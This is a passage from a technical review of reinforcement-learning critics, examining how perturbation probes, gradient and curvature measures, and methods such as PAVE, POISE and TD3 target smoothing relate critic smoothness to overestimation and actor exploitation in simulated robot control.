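A grid search involves no randomness and cannot get stuck at a local optimum, but it is practical only in very few dimensions. *POISE*, a 2026 paper on smoother control, evaluates the first critic at 121 points along a line through the executed action, clipped to the legal range. The line follows the direction in which the agent's actions vary most. The grid cannot miss a broad peak or trough on that line, but it gives no information about other directions. A full grid of 121 values for each of 12 joints would need about 10²⁵ evaluations.

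*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* also applies a limited perturbation to the action, but the agent executes the altered action, so the return measures how well the policy withstands interference. The critic could be rough or smooth whether or not the policy withstands it.

### Perturbing the state

Several papers measure a critic's smoothness by changing its other input. Shen and colleagues define the non-smoothness of a critic at a state-action pair as

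max (Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s̃,a))²

over states s̃ within a small distance of s, with the action held fixed. They average this over states and actions from the data and add it to the critic's loss in a version of DDPG. Their reason is that physical systems usually change smoothly from one state to the next, so nearby states should call for similar actions. They tuned the radius for each task, between 0.00001 and 0.1.

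The state-based measure can disagree completely with the probe. Suppose the state is a single number s. A critic equal to −a² + 0.1 sin(20a) in every state has a state-based reading of zero, yet its slope in a can trap the actor at a poor action. A critic equal to −a² + 0.1 sin(20s) can change by up to 0.17 when s changes by 0.1, but its error adds nothing to the action gradient, so an actor that climbs it reaches the best action in every state. State smoothness may still matter for bootstrapping, because the target uses the critic's value at the next state.

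The robot could execute any clipped action, but a perturbed state may combine joint angles, velocities and contacts that no real body could have, and training may never use the critic's score for such a state. Two nearby states can also have very different true values, for instance when one is just past the point where a fall becomes unavoidable.

Yang and colleagues used state perturbations to examine CQL, an offline algorithm that lowers the critic's scores for actions outside the data. They trained it on a dataset for a two-legged walker and perturbed normalised states by up to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.14 per component. As the limit rose, the critic's scores for the stored actions moved further from their original values, and they concluded that the critic was not smooth in the state. Their search chose the states that most changed the policy's output, rather than the critic's score, so the results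 give a lower bound on how much the critic's scores could change within each limit.

A third variant, the critic-guided attack on observations, searches near the true state s for the observation s̃ whose action π(s̃) gets the lowest score in s. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) used it against offline agents in *Towards Robust Policy*, with five projected steps of 0.01 and a radius of 0.05. This amounts to an action probe restricted to the actions the actor would choose for nearby observations. If the actor hardly responds to small changes in its observations, the critic's score hardly changes either, even if the critic is rough.

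These attacks also show how much random noise can miss. Nguyen and colleagues tested an offline version of TD3 on three movement tasks, where its normalised score was 0.87 without interference. Random noise in the observations lowered the score to 0.71, and the critic-guided search lowered it to 0.37. The noise came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the search's radius, so about a third of its components exceeded the limit on the search.

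## Does a high reading mean that the critic overestimates?

Not on its own. The probe compares two scores from the same critic, while overestimation is the gap between one score and the return the policy would actually earn. Write a₀ for the actor's action π(s) and ã for the perturbed action. Every score is a true value plus a critic error, so

Q̂(s,ã) − Q̂(s,a₀) = [Q^π(s,ã) − Q^π(s,a₀)] + [e(s,ã) − e(s,a₀)].

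The change in score is the change in true value plus the change in error. Overestimation is e(s,a₀), which appears only as part of the change in error, so any error that both actions share cancels.

Cho, Choi and Hong (2026), in *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same subtraction to analyse policy updates. They compute a predicted gain from the critic's slopes and list the differences between it and the real gain in return. One is the true change in value minus the critic's change. Their method does not limit this difference, and they note that even a smooth critic does not guarantee an improvement.

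We could calculate the overestimate at a₀ from the change in error if we knew the error at ã. For example, if the critic were accurate at ã, the drop in error from a₀ to ã would equal the overestimate at a₀. But the probe picks ã for its extreme score, so ã is a poor reference point.

### False alarms and misses

The table applies the equation to four cases. The first three use the two-sided search with ρ = 0.1, and the last uses an upward search with ρ = 0.3.

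| Critic and actor's action | Change in score | Change in true value | Change in error | Overestimate at actor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact critic for −20a², a = 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| −a² + 5, true value −a², a = 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 | 5 |
| −a² + 0.1 sin(20a), a = 0.075 | −0.159 | −0.025 | −0.134 | 0.10 |
| −a² + 0.1 sin(20a), a = 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.02 | 0.07 |

The exact critic for −20a² has no error, but it gives a reading of 0.2, higher than the 0.159 that the sine critic gives at its best action. The reading is higher because the task penalizes a small mistake 20 times as heavily. Any threshold low enough to flag the sine critic would also flag the exact one.

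A critic that adds 5 to every score overestimates, but the probe cannot detect this error. The reading is 0.01, the same as for an exact critic. Bootstrapping can build up such an error from much smaller ones, although it does not mislead the actor.

The reading could miss a larger error if the critic's output range is limited. Voelcker and colleagues built their critic to output a weighted average of 151 fixed values, the highest of which is 150 when the agent chooses a new action at every simulator step. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value exceeds 100. If such a critic put all its weight on the top value for every action in some state, it would overestimate by at least 50 there, and the reading would be zero. Nothing indicates that this happened in their runs, but if readings fell late in a diverging run, it would be necessary to check whether the critic's outputs were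 near the top of their range.

In the last line of the table, the actor is stuck at the poor peak where gradient ascent left it. The upward search finds the next peak, at 0.37, and nearly all of the rise in score is real improvement. An actor that moved there would be much better at the task, although the critic would overestimate its value slightly more, by 0.09 instead of 0.07. A two-sided search from 0.67 would instead find a fall of 0.51 at a = 0.92, of which 0.40 is real.

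The probe is meant for cases like the sine critic at its best action, where the error contributes 0.134 of the 0.159 reading. This contribution is larger than the overestimate of 0.10 because the error drops below zero as the action moves from a₀ to ã.

### Tasks where the true value really is steep

How often false alarms occur depends on the task. The true value in the equation is the expected return when the agent changes its action for one step and then follows the policy again. A robot with a stable gait can probably absorb most such changes if they are small, so its true value changes little and a high reading does point to error. False alarms occur in states where one slightly different action determines whether the robot falls or loses its grip.

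Contact makes such states common. *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (2017) used simple mechanical models to show that optimal value functions are generally not smooth when bodies make and break contact, because the outcome of a movement can jump or change slope abruptly. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assessed whether a smooth value function was a reasonable assumption for a set of benchmark tasks. It described the optimal value as still fairly smooth for a robot that touches only the ground, but predicted discontinuities for tasks with cubes, buttons or a ball, some of them from switches such as grasping and letting go. *Physics-informed Value Learner for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a training penalty on the value function's gradient offered little advantage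 in tasks of this kind, and attributed this to such discontinuities.

Steepness can also build up over time. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) showed in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that in some control problems the return varies so irregularly with the policy's weights that it has no gradient. They traced this to chaotic dynamics, in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially. Changing a single action can have a similar effect. If the consequences of the change grow by 2 percent per step and γ is 0.99, the discounted effect grows by about 1 percent per step (1.02 × 0.99 ≈ 1.01) until something like a fall or a joint limit stops it.

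*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) takes almost the same measurement as the probe but interprets it in the opposite way. The method holds an imitation policy fixed, trains an adversary to add small bounded disturbances to its actions, and scores each state by how much the worst disturbance would harm the outcome, according to a learned critic. The paper interprets a high score as a sign that the task requires precision in that state, whereas the probe's users would attribute a similar number to an error in the critic. Neither interpretation is safe without measured returns.

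A critic can even get a lower reading because it is wrong. Suppose a gripper holds a cube if a ≥ 0 and drops it otherwise, with true values of 1 and 0. An actor at a = −0.05 drops the cube. An exact critic has a reading of 1 there at ρ = 0.1, because the search crosses the jump. A network that smooths the jump into

Q̂(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−10a))

has a reading of only 0.24, yet it overestimates the actor's action by 0.38.

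This overestimate is useful, though, because the smoothed critic slopes towards a successful grasp, while the exact critic is flat at −0.05 and gives the actor no slope to follow. *CACTO-BIC* (Alboni, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect where the value jumps as the state changes, rather than the action. In its toy problem, a point can settle into either of two valleys, one worse than the other. Near the border between them, the trained critic overestimates the worse side, and the actor can follow the resulting slope towards the better valley. *CACTO-BIC* picks starting states where a second network predicts large critic errors, because the policy has most to gain there.

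### A scale that moves during training

Readings taken at different points in a run are hard to compare, even if the critic is always exact. A policy might earn a discounted return of 5 early in training and 80 later. A perturbation that makes the robot fall and lose all further reward reduces the return by about 5 at first and about 80 later, so the reading grows sixteenfold while the critic's error stays at zero.

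The reading also rises with the scale of the critic's outputs. If the critic outputs twice the true value everywhere, the reading doubles, whether returns are positive or negative. Such a critic overestimates when returns are positive, but on a task where every reward is a penalty it underestimates, for example by outputting −100 when the true value is −50.

Dividing a reading by the spread of measured returns helps, but the spread also changes. If the reading rises from 0.5 to 4 while the spread grows from 0.5 to 40, the scaled reading falls from 1 to 0.1. It makes sense to report both readings, along with the spread.

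### What the humanoid readings support

Voelcker and colleagues got lower readings on three humanoid tasks when they trained with model-generated data, and their separate plots of critic scores and returns show less overestimation. Both results fit their account, in which the actor searches for the critic's errors. But the evidence linking the readings to overestimation is weak, because it comes from a single training change that lowered both.

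The generated data could have corrected the level of the critic's scores at the current policy's actions and removed bumps in the scores between stored actions, without either effect causing the other. A better policy might also have reached states where small perturbations matter less.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that roughness causes overestimation. Overestimation was strongest early in training, but on two of the three tasks the gap in readings appeared only later. A small value scale early in training might have hidden the roughness, which is another reason to publish scaled readings.

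The paper does not report whether the critic overestimates more in states with higher readings, and it has no experiment that changes the critic's smoothness while keeping its data the same. The probe compares critic scores, and no robot executed the perturbed actions, so the result does not show that the generated data makes policies somewhat more stable against adversarial attacks, as an appendix claims.

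The agents that trained on generated data for random actions gained little from it. Running the probe on their critics could have helped to separate the explanations by showing whether that data also smoothed the critics. A smooth critic that still overestimated would be strong evidence against smoothness as the cause.

### Pairing each reading with rollouts

A sound test measures every term in the equation. The policy and critic stay frozen while the experimenter works through a sample of states:

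1. Run the probe from each state at several radii, say 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 of the action range, and keep the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring actions it finds.
2. Reset the simulator to the state, force the actor's action for one step, follow the policy afterwards and add up the discounted rewards. The critic's score minus this return is the overestimate.
3. Reset to the same state and do the same with each perturbed action. The difference between the returns is the true change.
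4. Subtract the true change from the change in score. What remains is the change in error.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a random action at the same distance, to find out how much the search adds to an ordinary perturbation.

For SAC, the returns must also include the bonus for unpredictable actions. Rollouts can be cut short. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, stopping after 500 steps leaves out at most 0.66 of a maximum discounted return of 100.

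If the simulator or the policy is random, both returns are noisy and their difference is even noisier. *Sample Complexity of Estimating the Policy Gradient for Nearly Deterministic Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out, for a related estimate, that using the same random numbers for both terms reduces the variance. Suppose single returns have a standard deviation of 10 and each action gets 64 rollouts. With independent noise, the standard error of the difference is 1.8. If shared noise gives the paired returns a correlation of 0.9, the standard error falls to 0.56. A true change of 1 would then be just detectable, whereas with independent noise it would be too small to detect.

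*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) notes that in the physics simulator MuJoCo, overwriting the observation does not change the underlying state, so the program has to reset the position and velocity vectors directly. A buffer that stores only observations may not contain enough information to do so. If the simulator has hidden variables, the experimenter has to guess them from the history. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) proves a limit on the error in rollouts from such guesses, but only on average. That may be enough to estimate an agent's mean overestimate, but it is not enough to compare individual states.

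With these measurements, the experimenter can test whether states with higher readings have larger overestimates, and whether the link remains after the true change is removed. A positive answer would describe only one moment in training. To serve as a warning, a reading at one checkpoint should predict overestimation at a later one better than information that is easier to obtain, such as the current overestimate, the value scale and the growth rate of the critic's scores. That growth rate predicted many of the explosions in the experiments of Bu and colleagues. States from one agent share a network, so the evidence has to come from many independent training runs, not just many states.

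### Published tests that come close

*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* runs an experiment with much of this design, though it tests other diagnostics. It took 128 stored state-action pairs from a simulated puzzle task and blended each action with a random one in six steps, from the original action to a completely random one. For each blended action, it averaged the returns of 64 rollouts that started with that action and then followed the trained policy for the rest of the episode. The prediction error is the gap between this average and the critic's prediction, scaled by the range of returns in the dataset.

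The experiment compared the error with two quantities that can be computed without rollouts. The disagreement between the agent's two critics had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the error, and the share of predicted returns above the dataset's 95th percentile had a rank correlation of 0.886. A value of 1 would mean that the two orderings match exactly.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each compares only six averages. With six items, 0.943 means that the two orderings differ by one swap of neighbours, and 0.886 means two swaps. Disagreement and error also both tend to grow as actions move away from the data, so a diagnostic that measured only the size of the blend might have done as well. The experiment used the absolute error, so it does not separate overestimates from underestimates, and it started from stored actions instead of the policy's.

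The same experiment also gives a reason to record task performance. A setting that shifted the training targets towards lower returns reduced the average overestimate from 0.38 to 0.105 of the return range, but the success rate fell from 49 to 36.5 percent. A milder, adaptive version reduced the overestimate to 0.165, with a success rate of 51.5 percent. The differences in success are about as large as the variation between runs, so they show only that less overestimation need not mean a better policy.

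*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) gives reason not to assume that a high reading predicts later overestimation. It studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and then continue online without it, when success often collapses within the first 100,000 steps. Metrics computed from the critic did not reliably predict which agents would collapse, and a penalty that slowed the critic's drift from its pretrained version did not prevent the collapse. Collapse and overestimation are different outcomes, so these results don't rule out using the probe as a warning.

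### When no reset is possible

On a real robot, the experimenter can seldom return to the same state in mid-stride, but the probe can still compare two critics that estimate the value of the same policy. For a given state and pair of actions, the true change in value is the same for both critics, so any difference between their changes in score is a difference in error. If one critic's score falls by 0.16 and the other's by 0.01, at least one of those changes is wrong by 0.075 or more. The experimenter cannot tell from this comparison which critic is wrong, or detect an error that both share.

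For some questions, it does not matter whether a change in the critic's score is real. If the actor's choice at the next state moves from a₀ to ã, the training target moves by γ times the change in score either way. Cho, Choi and Hong measure this movement using the actor's own next update instead of a worst-case search. To keep the movement small, they adjust how closely the actor must stay to the data. Across 15 offline tasks, this raised the average task score to 83.0, from 75.9 with a fixed setting.

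The probe can also help decide which actions to test when trials are limited. A robot can repeat a standing start many times, and the probe can identify a joint target where the critic predicts that a small change would cause a large gain or loss. If the change is safe to try, a few dozen attempts with each action would show whether the critic is right.

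## What do measures based on gradients and curvature show?

A critic is a differentiable network, so an experimenter can also judge its smoothness from its derivatives, without a search. The action gradient gives the slope of the critic's estimate, and the second derivatives describe how that slope changes. Like probe readings, both depend on the shape of the true value function as well as the shape of the critic's error.

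### How a slope relates to a probe reading

The critic's Lipschitz constant in the action is the smallest number L such that

|Q̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,b)| ≤ L‖a − b‖

for every state s and all legal actions a and b. It is the steepest slope the critic has anywhere. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, restate the standard result that L equals the largest gradient norm, provided the set of inputs contains the straight line between any two of its points. The local action-gradient norm, ‖∇_a Q̂(s,a)‖, is the slope at a single action.

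If the slope hardly changes within the search radius ρ, the probe reading is approximately ρ times the gradient norm at π(s). The norm to use, called the dual norm, depends on the shape of the search region. It is the sum of the absolute slopes for a box and the Euclidean length of the gradient for a ball. With slopes of 3 and 4 along two joints and ρ = 0.01, the reading is about 0.07 for a box and 0.05 for a ball. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derived this rule for attacks on image classifiers. It closely matched their experiments, though they warned that higher-order terms can dominate when the perturbation is not tiny.

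That warning matters more for an actor than for an image. Training moves the actor towards a peak of the critic, where the slope is zero, whereas nothing moves an image to a peak of the loss before the attack. For a single action component whose second derivative at the peak is −μ, the reading is about ½μρ². Doubling the radius therefore quadruples the reading at a peak but only doubles it on a steady slope, so readings at two small radii can distinguish the two.

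The earlier sine critics show how much the choice of measure matters. Each column takes the critic's own best action as the actor's action.

| | Exact critic, −a² | ω = 2 | ω = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at the actor's action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curvature μ at the actor's action | 2 | 2.1 | 42 |
| Steepest slope anywhere (L) | 2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Probe reading, ρ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.159 |

The local gradient norm does not detect the rough critic at all. The Lipschitz constant less than doubles, because the true value has a slope of 2 at the edges of the range. Only the curvature and the probe clearly separate the rough critic from the other two. The curvature formula predicts a reading of 0.21 for the rough critic, somewhat higher than the actual 0.159, because the critic bends less sharply away from its peak.

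### Estimating the steepest slope

No reading can exceed ρL, where L is the Lipschitz constant in the matching norm, so a small L would guarantee low readings. But computing L exactly is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) instead bounds L from below by the largest gradient norm in a sample of inputs, and from above by the product of layer norms.

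The norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input, which equals the matrix's largest singular value. The product also includes the steepest slope of each activation function. That slope is 1 for the common ReLU function and about 1.1 for SiLU, a smooth alternative that Lee and colleagues used in their critics. Two hidden SiLU layers therefore raise the bound by a factor of about 1.21. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger pointed out in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021) that this bound on the critic also limits the action gradient that reaches the actor.

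Multiplying the norms of a network's layers needs no data and little computation, but the product can be far higher than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, yet the product of their norms is 100. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the product also leaves out useful limits on the slopes of common activation functions.

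In a small classifier that Khromov and Singh trained, the lower bound was 136 and the upper bound was 389. They estimated from a dense sample of a million points that the true constant was near 144. For ResNet50, a deep image classifier, the bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Critics usually have only a few layers, so the gap should be smaller. However, the first layer of a critic receives the state as well as the action, so the layer product can also be large merely because the critic is steep in the state. Keeping only the first-layer weights that multiply the action would remove part of this excess.

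A finite bound is not evidence that a critic is smooth. The conditions for one in *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) require little more than finite weights and ordinary activation functions, which nearly every critic has.

The sampled lower bound is usually closer to the true value, but it depends on where the samples lie. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes extrapolating from sampled gradient norms to the likely maximum, which gives a tighter estimate but no guarantee. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images. If critics behave similarly, gradients at stored actions are a poor guide to gradients at the actor's actions, so experimenters should sample at π(s).

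### How the state moves the critic's best action

Lee and colleagues used second derivatives to explain action jitter. Their method, PAVE (Policy-Aware Value-field Equalization), is based on a calculation of how far the critic's best action moves when the state changes slightly.

Let a*(s) be the critic's best action in state s. If it lies inside the legal range, the action gradient there is zero:

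∇_a Q̂(s, a*(s)) = 0.

This holds in every nearby state too, so the total derivative of the left side with respect to s must also be zero. The state affects the gradient directly and also through the best action, which gives

∇²_sa Q̂ + ∇²_aa Q̂ · ∇_s a* = 0,

and therefore

∇_s a* = −(∇²_aa Q̂)⁻¹ ∇²_sa Q̂.

The mixed derivative ∇²_sa Q̂ measures how fast the action gradient changes with the state. The action Hessian ∇²_aa Q̂ measures how sharply the critic curves around its best action. If the mixed derivative's norm is at most M and the critic curves downwards by at least μ in every action direction, the best action moves by at most M/μ per unit of change in the state.

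For example, the critic Q̂ = sa − ½μa² has M = 1, and its best action is s/μ. If s changes by 0.1, the best action moves by 0.01 when μ = 10 and by 0.2 when μ = 0.5. The same change in gradient therefore moves the best action further when the peak is flatter.

The bound applies only while the best action stays on one peak. Adding a term sa to the rough sine critic gives Q̂ = −a² + 0.1 sin(20a) + sa. M is again 1 and μ is about 42, so the bound allows the best action almost no movement. But as s falls past about −0.16, a different peak becomes the highest and the best action jumps by 0.3. Lee and colleagues exclude ties between peaks, as well as best actions at the edge of the legal range.

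### What Lee and colleagues measured

PAVE adds three penalties to the critic's loss. Two penalize changes in the action gradient, one under small random changes of state and the other between consecutive states. The third applies when the critic's value curves downward too little as the action changes. The actor's update stays the same.

Lee and colleagues trained TD3 agents with and without these penalties on six simulated tasks. The table gives the results for ordinary TD3 first and PAVE second. A critic is concave at an action if its score curves downwards in every direction there. A gradient reversal occurs when the action gradients at two consecutive steps point more than 90 degrees apart.

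| Task | Concave at visited states | Gradient reversals | Largest mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 35% → 84% | 18.4% → 3.3% | 990 → 151 |
| Pendulum | 47% → 100% | 25.4% → 2.3% | 447 → 210 |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 100% → 99% | 1.6% → 1.0% | 16 → 26 |
| Hopper | 26% → 86% | 16.5% → 7.3% | 8,831 → 934 |
| Walker2d | 14% → 64% | 9.0% → 1.4% | 1,923 → 643 |
| Ant | 17% → 66% | 35.5% → 33.3% | 8,067 → 5,962 |

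Lee and colleagues report that the ordinary critics were concave in 14 to 47 percent of visited states, but that range excludes Reacher, where the critic was concave almost everywhere. Reacher was also the only task on which the largest mixed derivative rose under PAVE.

The concavity figures were measured at the actions the agent executed, but the theory requires concavity at the critic's peak. *POISE* found that executed actions can be far from a peak. It retrained the ordinary agents and searched uphill on the critic from each executed action to find a peak. On Hopper, where each of three action components runs from −1 to 1, the typical distance to the peak was 1.07. *POISE* also found that 24 to 32 percent of actions were close to the legal limits on four of the six tasks, although Lee and colleagues had expected this to be rare. Because many of the executed actions were not at a peak,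 the low concavity rates don't mean that the peaks are flat.

Counts of gradient reversals also need careful interpretation. If gradient directions were random, they would reverse half the time, so Ant's 35.5 percent is high. But near a peak, where the gradient is almost zero, a tiny movement across the peak reverses it, and this counts the same as the reversal of a steep slope. Even an exact critic's gradient may reverse when a foot lands and the robot needs a different correction.

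The size of the mixed derivative, like probe readings, depends on the scale of the critic's scores. On LunarLander, ordinary TD3's largest mixed derivative rose from 273 to 1,105 between 100,000 and 500,000 training steps. Lee and colleagues attribute such growth to an increasingly complex critic, but larger scores would also produce it. Doubling every score would double both M and μ but leave the ratio M/μ, the concavity rate and the reversal rate unchanged.

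### What the movement is worth

PAVE penalises a change in the action gradient equally whether the peak is sharp or flat. *POISE*, which builds on PAVE, combines gradient change and curvature in one quantity. Let ā be the critic's best action in state s, and let s' be the next state. Write u for the action gradient at (s', ā), and B for the action Hessian with its sign reversed. For a small change d in the action,

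Q̂(s', ā + d) ≈ Q̂(s', ā) + u·d − ½dᵀBd.

The right side is highest at d = B⁻¹u, which the paper calls the greedy shift. This shift estimates how far the action the critic rates highest moves across the transition. At this d, the right side equals ½uᵀB⁻¹u, the gain in score from making that move. The paper calls this gain hold-regret because an agent that keeps the old action forgoes it.

With one action component and u = 0.4, a curvature of 2 gives a shift of 0.2 in the action and a difference of 0.04 in the critic's value. A curvature of 40 gives a shift of only 0.01 and a difference of 0.002. POISE penalises this difference in value, so training can reduce the penalty either by steadying the gradient or by sharpening the peak. Where the critic is not concave, POISE uses the absolute value of each curvature, with a minimum, to keep the penalty positive.

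On the same six tasks with TD3, POISE reduced a score for action jitter by a factor of 5.9 on average, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. A fourteenfold reduction on LunarLander raises that average, and the geometric means are 4.5 for POISE and 1.9 for PAVE. Return rose by 14 percent on Ant and fell by 11 percent on Hopper, and the change was statistically unclear on the other four tasks.

The researchers chose the penalty's weight for each task using the same runs whose results they reported. A single rule for the weight, set on separate runs, reduced jitter by a similar factor (6.2), but the return on Hopper was 26 percent below the ordinary agent's. With the original weights and five new training seeds, the return on Hopper was higher than the ordinary agent's (3,504 against 2,692). The reduction in jitter is well supported, but the effect on Hopper's return is uncertain.

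The theory fits ordinary critics less well. Its conditions include an interior peak that stays on the same branch from one state to the next. All the conditions held at once in 9 percent of states on LunarLander, 25 percent on Pendulum and 81 percent on Reacher, but in at most 2 percent on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. Across 150 critics trained without POISE, the size of the greedy shift (average rank correlation 0.60) also predicted changes in the executed action slightly worse than the plain change in gradient did (0.64).

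### Does jitter reveal exploitation?

Both papers aim to reduce action jitter, not overestimation, and neither compares the critic's scores with measured returns, so their link to exploitation is indirect. *Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an aggressive actor might exploit spuriously large gradients in the critic, but this is a motivation for its method, not a finding.

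Jitter and exploitation can occur separately. The rough sine critic can trap an actor at a false peak, but its mixed derivative and greedy shift are both zero because it has the same shape in every state. An exact critic for the true value −(a − 10s)² has no errors to exploit, but it has M = 20 and μ = 2, so its best action moves ten times as far as the state, as the task requires.

The experiments support one step in the exploitation account, that the critic's local shape influences the actor's behaviour. PAVE and POISE change only the critic's loss, yet the actor's behaviour changed substantially. *POISE* also plotted slices through ordinary critics and found several ridges, with the highest point jumping between them from step to step. An actor that follows the gradient can get stuck on such a surface, as it did with the rough sine critic. But we can't tell from the plots which ridges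 are errors.

Evidence from Hopper suggests that a rough critic need not overestimate. Ordinary TD3's mixed derivative was larger on Hopper than on the other five tasks, but TD3's critics almost never overestimated in the Hopper experiment of *A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning*. The comparison is only suggestive because these were separate training runs. The returns in *POISE* are also inconclusive. If false bumps had greatly reduced the agents' reward, smoothing them should have raised returns on more than one task, unless the penalty also removed useful detail.

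Smoothing could even increase exploitation. With POISE, the typical distance between the executed action and the critic's peak fell from 1.07 to 0.19 on Hopper and from 1.25 to 0.14 on Walker2d. Getting closer to the peak helps the actor if the peak is in the right place, but it also makes the actor exploit any remaining error more fully. Paired rollouts at the executed action and at the peak would show which effect is larger.

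PAVE's most striking gain in return was on a humanoid task that ordinary TD3 barely learned, where the average rose from 309 to 2,894. Less exploitation could explain the improvement, but so could a steadier learning signal, even if overestimation did not change.

### Why a flat critic is also a problem

A critic that gives every action the same score has a Lipschitz constant of zero in the action and a mixed derivative of zero, but it also gives the actor no gradient for improving its policy. Khromov and Singh say more generally that a function with a Lipschitz constant near zero everywhere is essentially useless.

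A partly flattened critic can be worse than a rough one, because small errors then move its peak further. Suppose the true value has a curvature of 2 and the critic adds an error with a constant slope of 0.2. The critic's peak is then 0.1 from the best action, and choosing it lowers the true value by 0.01. If smoothing reduces the critic's curvature to 0.2 but leaves the error unchanged, the peak is 1 from the best action and the loss in true value rises to 1.

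PAVE's curvature penalty is meant to prevent this flattening. In a separate set of runs on Walker2d, the two gradient penalties alone raised the jitter score from 1.83 to 2.10, while all three penalties together lowered it to 1.48. In an extreme case, Lee and colleagues applied spectral normalisation, which limits each layer's norm, to the critic. The jitter score fell to 0.00, but the return on Walker2d fell from 4,834 to 14. The critic was still concave in 18 percent of visited states, slightly more than the ordinary critic, because the concavity rate measures only the direction of the curvature, not its size. *POISE* used a milder version, normalising one layer of each critic, and this did not cause a collapse.

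None of the measures below can detect an error that raises every action's score equally, and without measured returns they cannot distinguish a false slope from a true one.

| Measure | What it detects | Cost | Other blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm at π(s) | Steep slope at the actor's action | One gradient per state | Sharp peaks, where the slope is zero |
| Largest sampled gradient norm | Steepest slope in the sample | One gradient per sampled pair | Steeper places outside the sample |
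| Product of layer norms | Upper limit on the slope everywhere | Very low; needs no data | Often far too high; includes steepness in the state |
| Action curvature | Sharp, flat or missing peaks | About one extra gradient pass per action component | Errors with a constant slope |
| Gradient reversals | Changes in the direction of the slope between steps | One gradient per step | Whether the slopes are large or tiny |
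| M/μ and greedy shift | A preferred action that moves with the state | Second derivatives in each state | Errors shared by all states; jumps between peaks |
| Perturbation probe | Largest change in score within a chosen distance | About 100 gradients per state | Changes beyond the radius; peaks the search misses |

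## Which remedies work, and do they work by smoothing the critic?

A critic can be smooth and still wrong, so a remedy for critic exploitation need not change the critic's shape. Some remedies flatten the critic, which makes false slopes less steep. Others lower its value estimates, constrain the actor, or train the critic on the actions the actor chooses. These other remedies may smooth the critic as a side effect, so a remedy's purpose does not establish how it works.

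### Averaging over nearby actions

TD3's target policy smoothing adds random noise ε to the action in the training target:

y = r + γQ̂(s', π(s') + ε)

Fujimoto and colleagues drew ε from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and clipped it to between −0.5 and 0.5. Each update uses one draw, but over many updates the critic learns from the average score of the actions around π(s'). A narrow peak adds little to that average, and so to the target, even if the actor has learned to choose the action at the peak.

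In the two sine critics, averaging with this noise leaves about 92 percent of the slow error, 0.1 sin(2a), but less than 1 percent of the fast one, 0.1 sin(20a). It also lowers the true value, −a², by about 0.04 everywhere, because noise usually makes a good action worse.

Fujimoto and colleagues expected target smoothing to smooth the value estimate, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. It averages the critic's score over noisy actions at the next state before passing it back, while the actor still climbs the unaveraged score. In a task that ends after one action, the target contains no next action, so the noise has no effect. Target smoothing therefore stops a narrow false peak from inflating the scores of earlier actions, but it doesn't necessarily remove the peak.

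To find out how much each part of TD3 contributes, Fujimoto and colleagues removed one at a time and averaged the returns of ten runs:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without the lower of two scores | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |

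Removing target smoothing reduced the return by 28 percent on Hopper and by almost nothing on Ant. Taking the lower of two critics' scores mattered far more than target smoothing on three of the four tasks.

Na and Lee use the same kind of noise in the target and also change the actor's update. Their algorithm, Soft DDPG, tries random actions ã around π(s) and moves the actor by the average of

(1/σ²) (ã − π(s)) Q̂(s,ã), times ∇_φ π(s),

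where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Each displacement counts in proportion to its score, so the actor moves towards the side where scores are higher. On average, this equals a step up the slope of the Gaussian-averaged critic, and the algorithm never computes an action gradient.

Here the actor does climb a smoother surface. With σ = 0.2, averaging cuts the steepest slope of the fast sine error from 2 to 0.0007. Ascent from a = 0.8 no longer stops at the false peak at 0.67 and ends very near the best action. Averaging barely changes the slow error, but that error was doing little harm.

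The drawback is that the update is noisy. If every score is near 50, a single sample gives a slope estimate with a standard deviation of about 50/0.2 = 250, while the true slope at a = 0.8 is −1.6. Averaging about 24,000 samples would reduce the noise to the size of the true slope. Subtracting a typical score from Q̂(s,ã) would remove most of this noise without changing the average, but the published algorithm uses the whole score.

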